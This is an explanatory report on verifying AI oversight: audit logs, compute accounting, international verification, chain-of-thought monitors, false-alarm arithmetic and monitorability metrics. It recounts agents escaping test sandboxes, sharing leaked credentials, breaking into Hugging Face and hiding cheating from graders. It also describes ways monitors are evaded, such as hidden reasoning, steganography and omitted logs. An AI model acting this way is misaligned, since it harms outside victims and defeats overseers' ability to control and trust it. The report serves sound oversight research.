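The proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A model takes one such step for each token it writes, so a 2,000-token answer would need about 18 days of proving. A monitor that only had to output "safe" or "unsafe" would need far fewer steps, but it would have to read sessions that may be very long.

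More recent work has not closed the gap. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it handles only one 512-token example at a time and adds up measurements of separate operations to estimate the total computing requirements. Specialized chips could speed up these proofs, but of the 20 hardware designs reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), only three had been tried on machine learning, all on convolutional networks, an older architecture than the one used in today's language models.

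Even if such proofs were free, they would apply only to computations that the laboratory chose to prove.

### Sessions that never reach the log

None of these tools can check a session that a laboratory runs without logging, because the auditor can't sample it, re-run it or ask for a proof about it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their design.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows that better cryptography cannot reveal what a laboratory leaves out of its logs. Two laboratories could have identical logs even if one logged everything and the other left out a session that broke the rules. The signatures and fingerprints would be valid in both cases, so an auditor who saw only the logs could not tell the laboratories apart. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's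 own software. A chain of fingerprints over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The auditor therefore needs a separate record of what ran, such as the scheduler's list of the jobs it assigned to chips. The auditor should compare this record with the session log, looking for jobs with no logged session and logged sessions with no job. If the laboratory rents its chips, the cloud company's bills are better evidence than the scheduler's list, because another company writes them.

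A cruder check is to account for all the computing power. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips for its internal agents (the numbers are invented). In 30 days they provide 720,000 chip-hours. The million logged sessions used 600,000 of these, and maintenance and idle time took up another 84,000. That leaves 36,000 chip-hours, or 5%, enough for 60,000 more sessions of average length. If those sessions took place without a monitor, true coverage was about 94%, although a perfect sample from the log would have indicated more than 99%. Totals like these are too imprecise to verify a 99% rule on their own, but they can show whether the scheduler's records are badly incomplete.

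Power meters could provide an independent estimate of how hard the chips worked. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the operator controls the chips' speed, number formats and idle states, which all affect how much computing it could hide within a given power draw. A meter also can't confirm that the declared work took place, so auditors would have to combine metering with re-running the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a harder case, in which an operator hides training inside workloads declared as ordinary model use.

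### Which tools are available now?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It compares academic research with May 2026 product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | 15 | Counting the tokens each request uses, signing an agent's tool calls, exposing chains of thought, limiting how much a customer can use, switching off a deployment |
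| Two to three years away | 2 | Secure hardware that attests to how a model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, and hardware certificates for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the power and cost of each request |

The figure of 15 is less encouraging than it looks, because "available" means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could rely on it. For instance, companies publish capability test results, but none of the providers signs them in a way that outsiders could verify.

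Ansari also rated each tool against 12 kinds of adversary, based on resources and role, and found none adequate against a state. For a common standard, the relevant adversary is often the deployer, the company that runs the model. Against a deployer with moderate resources, only signed tool calls and secure hardware were adequate, and the rating for secure hardware assumes that providers start to offer it with their models. Chain-of-thought monitoring was inadequate because the deployer can switch off access to the reasoning.

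The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person independently rated seven of the tools and gave five of them the same rating. The ratings also concern products sold to customers. A laboratory's internal systems may be better or worse, and these systems matter most for the rule about internal agents.

Ansari concludes that secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and output certificates can't work under pure self-regulation, because somebody independent has to verify them. He adds that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could change this. SAFA, the planned standards body, would certify auditors, so it could fill that role if it were independent enough of its founders.

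### What rival states would need

A government can regulate its own companies with fairly simple tools. It can require committed logs, send inspectors to compare them with the scheduler's records, and prosecute a company that lies. Rival states, such as the United States and China, can't do this to each other.

| | Domestic regulator | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden computers | Can demand records and search premises | Must track chips, negotiate inspections or rely on spies |
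| Trusting the equipment | Can choose its own devices and suppliers | Need devices that both sides can examine and neither can secretly alter |
| Protecting secrets | Can bind its officials to confidentiality | Must assume that the other side would steal models and code |
| Responding to a violation | Can fine a company or restrict its models | Have no common court with power over both |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the problem in two. States would have to check that the computing they declare to each other follows the rules, and that there is no large-scale computing they have not declared. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence:

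- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Whistleblowing and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make much more progress.

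Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers can now spread training across many sites. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

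States would also need somewhere to re-run each other's work. Neither side would send its best model to the other's computers, so Scher and Thiergart propose data centres that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit would be difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic to be checked in these trusted centres. The device would make it harder to send out the results of secret work, but it would not directly prevent the work.

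These methods work better for verifying a limit on training than a rule about monitoring. Training a frontier model takes many chips, and Baker and colleagues only try to cover projects that use thousands of chips for months. A few hundred unmonitored agents could run on far fewer. Scher and Thiergart think the best way to monitor every copy of a model may be to stop it from leaving a known data centre and watch that data centre closely. Even then, a state would have to let its rival verify how it monitors agents that may be doing military or commercial work. It would probably agree only if the checks ran inside secure hardware that both sides trusted, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

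Developing better hardware is somewhat urgent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that controls built into chips are practical while chip manufacturing is so concentrated, and that this will not last indefinitely. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one type of tamper-resistant processor, which inspectors could attach to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test.

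## How does chain-of-thought monitoring work, and what does it catch?

Proof that a monitor read every session is of little use if the monitor can't recognise a harmful plan. As of early December 2026, the evidence that monitors can recognise one comes from experiments and from a few serious incidents that companies re-examined. In the experiments, monitors usually caught much more when they could read a model's reasoning. The incidents mostly support this finding, but in one the reasoning misled the monitor.

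### From written reasoning to an alert

The agent in the earlier example decided to overwrite a test file instead of fixing the software. A monitor would handle its session roughly like this (the scores are invented):

1. The agent writes its reasoning and proposes an action, in this case replacing the file.
2. The monitor receives the reasoning, the action and the agent's instructions, along with a description of what to look for.
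3. The monitor gives the session a suspicion score from 0 to 100. An agent that breaks an instruction after writing that nobody will look might score 85.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold that the laboratory has chosen. With a threshold of 70, this session raises an alert.
5. The alert triggers a response. The system may block the action, ask the agent for a different one, end the session or send the record to a person.

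OpenAI's monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The monitors examine sequences of activity as well as single actions, since a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look ordinary.

A monitor can work live or offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An offline monitor reads the record later, so it can't prevent the first harmful act, but it can read more slowly and carefully. In Anthropic's offline system, a Claude model reads the records and a filter then removes likely false alarms. About 50 records a week reach the company's researchers, according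 to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's document.

Labs also need rules for responding to alerts. At OpenAI, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible because an uncertain responder would otherwise be tempted to let an expensive run continue. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page.

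A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. How many false alarms a laboratory can tolerate depends on how disruptive each one is. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the response is minor, such as having the agent try again. Waking an engineer or stopping a large training run is far more disruptive.

### Why the reasoning is there to read

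Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's plans might appear in its chain of thought. One is necessity, since a Transformer needs its own text as working memory for long reasoning. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and anyone who reads the paper can follow the working. A model planning a cyberattack that takes several days to plan would probably also need to write out its reasoning.

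Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, people may not be able to understand the text, because the model could use ordinary words with private meanings. By default, though, models use language much as people do, since they first learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

The other reason is propensity. Models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Overwriting a test file takes very little planning, so a monitor that spots the plan in advance relies on the model's habit of thinking out loud. This is a weaker basis for safety, because further training could change the habit, and a model that knew about the monitor might behave differently. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

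A reasoning model may write down a plan to cheat because developers usually reward the final result and leave the chain of thought ungraded. A model that would lose reward for telling the user about the plan loses nothing for writing it in its reasoning. Older models reasoned step by step only when a user asked them to. Their reasoning was part of the answer, so it was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless.

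As a result, models have written frank statements such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", according to Korbak and colleagues. In another of their examples, a model explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to, which meant that an attacker had planted instructions there. Reasoning can also reveal, before a model has done anything wrong, that it is only pretending to share its developer's goals.

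However, some dangerous acts need hardly any reasoning. An agent with the right permissions can delete a database with a single command. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is safe, though a plan to cheat is still a strong reason to investigate.

### What the experiments found

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential early study in which a less capable model monitored a reasoning model for cheating on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught considerably more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions.

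The researchers then tried to train away the cheating by penalising the reasoning model when the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down that it intended to. A laboratory that looked only at its monitor's alerts would have concluded that the problem was going away. The result is old for this field, and companies have long since surpassed the model tested, but it is the main reason developers now try not to train on the text their monitors read.

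A company can train on its models' chains of thought without knowing it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic discovered that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it added technical protections against a repeat. A rule against such training would therefore not, on its own, prevent accidental violations.

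Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. If developers use a monitor to find and remove training tasks that reward cheating, they may gradually favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect. Korbak and colleagues raise this as a possibility, not an established effect. They also don't want an absolute ban on shaping the chain of thought, because some of this training might make models reason more safely, which could outweigh a small loss in what monitors can detect.

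Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined the necessity argument in July 2025. They found that models struggled to hide their plans from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. This supports using monitors to catch complex attacks, but it provides little evidence about simple harmful acts or much more capable models.

The broadest of these tests, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some evaluations, researchers changed something about a task, such as by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could detect that the change had influenced the model. In almost every setting, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than those with access to only actions and answers.

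Several of the other findings are useful for designing a monitor:

- Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.
- More capable monitors did better. Giving a monitor more time to think also helped, and it helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought.
- Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", improved detection. Most of the new information came from its reasoning about the question and not from its answer.
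- Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. This fits with Baker's result, because ordinary training for correct answers does not penalise particular thoughts.

The results also varied with the type of misbehaviour. The monitor did very badly on one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user, perhaps because a model doesn't need a plan to agree with someone. An average over many tests would hide that weakness, which is one of the difficulties in comparing laboratories. OpenAI also warns that its test situations may be unrealistic and that models may increasingly recognise them as tests.

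### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harsher test of oversight at OpenAI, although the company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running at the time. The agents responsible were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models find and exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Rather than give up, the agents usually looked for solutions elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

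They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they all used Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and they turned it into a message board and then into a route to the internet. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant it was |
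| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, having already gained administrator access | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Rebuilt the message board, reached the internet again and shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | Did not detect it |
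| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | Responded to a security alert, began stopping the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

In the Hugging Face incident, a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have found plenty of evidence of misconduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote about attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." A second agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part and wrote down why. The models also tried to conceal their cheating from the automated graders, but they stated this openly in their chains of thought, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the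 logs its monitors read.

OpenAI already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had no chain-of-thought monitor on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The claim that the monitor would have raised an alert is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI might not have prevented the attack even with an alert. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, but the run continued. Without the new rule about pausing, the run might also have continued after an alert on 9 or 10 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concluded that the company had missed or failed to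 act on several warnings.

Outsiders have examined only part of this history. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June, which would have been the best evidence of how OpenAI handled alerts.

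### What Anthropic's monitors would have caught

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. In all four, Claude was told during an outside partner's hacking exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

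In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment that tested several kinds of monitor on the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library | Internal research model, which entered an unrelated organisation's system | Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for escapes from test environments | Catches this behaviour reliably | Catches this behaviour reliably | Catches this behaviour reliably |
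| Classifiers that stop customers using Claude for hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| "Auto mode" classifier, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor that reads the chain of thought | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

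The bottom row matters most for chain-of-thought monitoring. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor relied on this claim and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. In the research model's case, however, the monitor needed the reasoning, because the actions alone gave little indication that anyone had been harmed.

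A monitor could perhaps score every session twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raise an alert if either score was high. Based on Anthropic's figures, this would probably have caught all three incidents. Scoring twice would also cost more and produce more false alarms, so someone would need to test it on ordinary sessions first. Anthropic says it is working to make its offline monitor harder to mislead in this way.

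Mythos 5's written reasoning was also a poor guide to what the model understood. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude appeared to attack real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the model wrote. Its researchers replayed parts of the session with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence to justify continuing. A monitor should therefore check a model's excuses against its actions.

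The hacking classifiers' perfect record in the table is less impressive than it looks, because they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each session, and the instructions for a hacking exercise are enough to trigger them. Anthropic doesn't use them in such evaluations because they would also interrupt legitimate tests.

### What these reconstructions can prove

Running a monitor on an old incident can show that the warning signs were in the record and that the monitor can recognise them. It can also expose a weakness, as with Mythos 5. Anthropic's assessment is more informative than OpenAI's claim because it gives separate results for each monitor and includes a failure.

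Neither reconstruction shows how well a monitor would have worked at the time. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour in past records. It doesn't say how much this helped the system in its claim, and a monitor improved using a known attack may do worse on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also doesn't say how many harmless sessions the same monitor would have flagged that week.

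Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, makes a similar objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. He argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting harm in one session is different from raising useful alerts across millions. The distinction is right, but he understates the protection, since Anthropic's offline monitor flagged two of three real attacks and some monitoring systems already operate on a large scale.

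Selection bias is also a problem, because companies can test their monitors only on incidents they know about, and they are more likely to discover an incident if the model wrote openly about its plans or an outside victim complained. In a fairer test, the monitor and its threshold would be fixed in advance. Outside testers would then mix records of harmful sessions that the developers hadn't seen into a large number of ordinary ones, and measure how many harmful sessions the monitor caught, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took for a person to act.

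### How many alerts are real

The false alarms matter so much because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that a laboratory runs 1,000,000 sessions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it will produce:

- 9.5 real alerts (95% of 10)
- about 1,000 false alarms (0.1% of 999,990)

Only about one alert in 106 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

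$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + a\,(1-p)}$$

When *p* is tiny, improving detection hardly changes this share. Even if the monitor caught all 10 harmful sessions, only one alert in 101 would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but half the alerts would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless session in 105,000.

Lowering the threshold would make the problem worse. If the monitor then caught 99% of harmful sessions but flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would add, on average, less than half a real alert and about 9,000 false alarms a month.

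Real incidents can be much rarer than in this example. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. A monitor with the rates above would have raised about 481,000 false alarms on those transcripts, or roughly 72,000 alerts for each real one. Milder misbehaviour is far more common, so the right figure for *p* depends on what the monitor is supposed to find.

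It also matters whether the rates apply to sessions or to actions. Long sessions can contain a thousand actions or more. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, about 63% of harmless thousand-action sessions will raise at least one false alarm. Two laboratories could both report a rate of 0.1% but give their reviewers very different amounts of work if one measures it per action and the other per session.

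The first example produces about 1,010 alerts a month. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 337 hours, or roughly the full-time work of two people. At 50 a week, the number that reportedly reaches Anthropic's researchers, one month's alerts would take 20 weeks to review. If a second-stage filter removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real alerts, reviewers would see about 59 cases a month, and roughly one in seven would be real, but the whole system would catch 85.5% of harmful sessions instead of 95%.

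A standard therefore has to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and require enough capacity to review the alerts in time. If it set only a detection rate, a laboratory could comply by flagging everything and reading almost none of it. A monitor that never raised an alert would satisfy a false-alarm limit on its own. The detection rate should also apply to the system as a whole, including any filter between the monitor and the reviewers.

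The reviewers can fail too. Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some monitor warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. This is an easy mistake when nearly every alert is false. In the example above, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time and would miss every attack. Testers could check for this by planting known cases in the reviewers' queue as well as in the sessions the monitor reads.

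## Can monitorability be measured the same way everywhere?

A minimum detection rate works as a common rule only if every laboratory measures detection the same way. As of early December 2026, laboratories used different tests, monitors and formulas, so a score of 90% at one company could mean better or worse monitoring than 90% at another.

### Five indicators

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five indicators that developers would report regularly, such as every quarter or with each new model. They treat monitoring as a chain of conditions. The written reasoning has to exist and be necessary for hard tasks, people have to be able to read it, and it has to match what the model actually computed. The monitor then has to catch harm, and has to do so better with the reasoning than without it. Each condition has its own indicator:

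| Indicator | What the developer would provide | The failure it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw traces and relevant architecture details, for qualified outsiders | The model does much of its reasoning without writing it down |
| Legibility | An average score from 0 to 4 | The text drifts into a shorthand that people can't follow |
| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test | The text misrepresents how the model reached its answer |
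| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitoring system | The monitor is weak, or believes the model's excuses |
| Uplift | Monitor results with the reasoning alone, the actions alone, and both | Reading the reasoning adds little |

Access to the traces comes first because outsiders can't reproduce the other four results without it. Davies and Bearman would limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators, since rivals could train their own models on raw traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Ordinary customer access is a poor substitute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

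On the legibility scale, 0 means unintelligible and 4 means easy to follow. Researchers calibrate an AI model against human ratings, and the model then assigns the scores. It judges only whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the text without help, not whether the reasoning is correct. The July version of the paper instead proposed measuring the proportion of the reasoning that counted as human language. A model could probably have done well on that measure by using ordinary words with private meanings, so the new scale is an improvement. But the switch shows that researchers are still working out how to measure even the simplest of these properties.

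A legibility score also depends on the task and the reader. The UK institute could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but it found more unclear phrases than in earlier models, though it expected context to explain some of them. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible late in long tasks. A score based on single questions might therefore overstate how legible an agent's reasoning is when it works for days.

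Davies and Bearman chose their indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how informative each one is and how easily outsiders could verify it. They left out the pressure that training puts on the chain of thought, which they call the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. They gave it only 12 points out of 25, largely because outsiders can't verify it and companies consider it highly sensitive. An accident like Anthropic's, in which some training runs rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself, would therefore show up only if it also worsened one of the five indicators. Embedded evaluators who can read training records could check for such accidents directly.

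The scoring was also subjective, as the paper acknowledges. One author assigned the scores, another reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers then commented on the top candidates. Nobody scored the list independently, and only the ends of the scale were defined. Two of the choices were tie-breaks. The exact ranking therefore means little, but the reasons for wanting each indicator don't depend on it.

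### Three ways reasoning can be unfaithful

Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to test because nobody can look up what a model computed and compare it with what the model wrote. Davies and Bearman describe three kinds of failure, each of which needs its own test.

A model can settle on an answer and then write plausible reasons for it, which researchers call post-hoc rationalisation. To test for this, they plant a cue, such as a note in a history question that a professor favours option C, and look at cases where the cue made the model switch to C. If the chain of thought gives historical reasons for C without mentioning the professor, it omits the real cause of the switch. The test is convincing for planted cues, but it can't cover influences that researchers didn't think of.

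A model could also benefit from writing out its reasoning even if it didn't use the content, because every word it writes gives it more computation. Researchers test for this by altering or removing parts of the reasoning and letting the model continue. If they change a figure in one step of a calculation from 40 to 70 and the final answer stays the same, the model may not have been using that step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

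The third failure is steganography, in which harmless-looking text carries a hidden message, for example through the choice between two synonyms. To test for this, researchers have another model paraphrase the reasoning, then check whether the first model still solves the task. A drop in performance suggests that the exact wording carried information an ordinary reader would miss. Performance could also drop because the paraphrase left out an important number, so someone has to check the paraphrases too.

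A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so Davies and Bearman want developers to report all three, both before and after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Worse results afterwards would suggest that post-training had damaged the reasoning. None of the three leading developers reports a full set of these results.

### What the laboratories disclose

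Davies and Bearman audited the latest system cards and a year of published research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covering disclosures up to mid-October 2026. They found that all three companies fully disclosed uplift but only partly disclosed the other four indicators.

The paper concludes that reporting all five indicators is feasible because each has been reported by at least one developer. But four of the five received only partial marks, typically because a company covered a single subject or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Reporting a faithfulness result from one kind of test is much easier than running all three kinds in several subjects before and after post-training, and nobody has yet shown that a company can run the full set of tests for every major release.

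The uplift results aren't comparable, even where companies receive full marks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind report how monitors perform when they see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent carries out a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Anthropic's full mark looks generous, because the indicator requires all three conditions across several kinds of threat. Of the chosen indicators, uplift is the one the companies disclose most about, but Davies and Bearman also rate it the hardest for outsiders to verify, with 2 points out of 5.

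### OpenAI's test suite

The nearest thing to a shared test is the suite that OpenAI introduced in December 2025, which Melody Guan and colleagues describe in their paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour. The property doesn't have to be harmful. It could be whether the model used a particular hint. The suite has three types of test, each with its own way of establishing the right answer:

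- Intervention tests, like those described earlier, ask the monitor whether a hint or another change to the task influenced the model's answer.
- Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use something that the testers can check separately, such as whether the model's code cheats, and ask the monitor to predict it.

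OpenAI used the suite to test a family of models that differed by a factor of about 100 in pretraining compute, the computing power used in the first stage of training. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its behaviour was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computing power to run, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The evidence for the size of this tax is limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend.

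A model doesn't have a single monitorability score, because the result changes with how much reasoning the model does. When OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the medium reasoning setting, Astra scored lower on almost every test, partly because it wrote much less at that setting. When the two wrote chains of thought of similar length, the gap narrowed on several tests. Comparing models at the same setting better reflects what a monitor would face in practice, while comparing them at similar lengths helps explain the cause. If a common standard allowed either method, a laboratory might choose the one that made its model look better.

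A higher score can also be misleading. In one SHADE-Arena task, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. Monitors that saw only the actions caught Astra more often, so Astra scored better because it hid the leak less effectively. On another test, much of the difference between the models came from only two cases that the monitor missed. OpenAI found these problems by reading individual records, which outsiders could not do with only the published scores.

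In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the suite's data and the code for calculating its scores, partly so that other developers could report comparable results. It left out some tests that rely on private or restricted data. In the original paper, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had seemed to fall late in a training run. The release post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), corrected this result, as the fall was probably noise.

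The error arose because testers can't see directly whether a hint influenced the model. They run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and compare how often the model gives the hinted answer. If the hint has no effect, the runs with the hint will still give that answer more often about half the time, by chance. The original method kept all of these problems and, in effect, penalised the monitor for missing an influence that didn't exist. The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint has a clear effect, and the rest to score the monitor. If fewer than 10% of problems show a clear effect, OpenAI doesn't report a score. If a standard specified only the tests, laboratories could handle such cases differently and get different results from the same data.

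### Why two scores of 90% can differ

Suppose that two laboratories both report 90% detection, but one wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases and the other 10%. OpenAI's suite combines the two kinds of error in a score called g-mean². In its simplest form, it multiplies the detection rate, *d*, by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes. If *a* is the false-alarm rate, the score is:

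$$d\,(1-a)$$

The first laboratory scores 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the second scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

Other researchers calculate their results differently. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score with no penalty for false alarms. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, which averages the two rates instead of multiplying them. The same two laboratories would look quite different under each approach:

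| Score | Laboratory with 1% false alarms | Laboratory with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| g-mean² | 0.891 | 0.81 |

The choice of metric can change a conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested a monitor on a model whose answers were nudged either explicitly or implicitly. The monitor's detection rate was 11 points higher for explicit nudges, but g-mean² was almost the same (0.496 against 0.486) because the extra detections came with extra false alarms.

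For intervention tests, the full formula is more complicated. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets it out, the detection rate is first adjusted for the fact that a model sometimes gives the hinted answer anyway. Say a model picks option C 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of every 60 hinted answers, or two thirds, so a good monitor should flag at least two thirds of them. If it flags 60%, its adjusted detection rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.667, or 90%. The formula then multiplies this by the square root of *t*₀ × *t*₁:

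$$\min\left(1, \frac{0.60}{0.667}\right)\times\sqrt{t_0\,t_1}$$

Here *t*₀ is the share of cases without a hint that the monitor correctly passes, and *t*₁ is the same share for cases where the model saw the hint but gave another answer. If both are 0.99, the result is again 0.891, and if both are 0.90, it is 0.81. So the simple calculation agrees with OpenAI's metric when the two shares are equal, provided that "90% detection" means the adjusted rate. A laboratory that used the raw rate would have reported 60% for the same performance.

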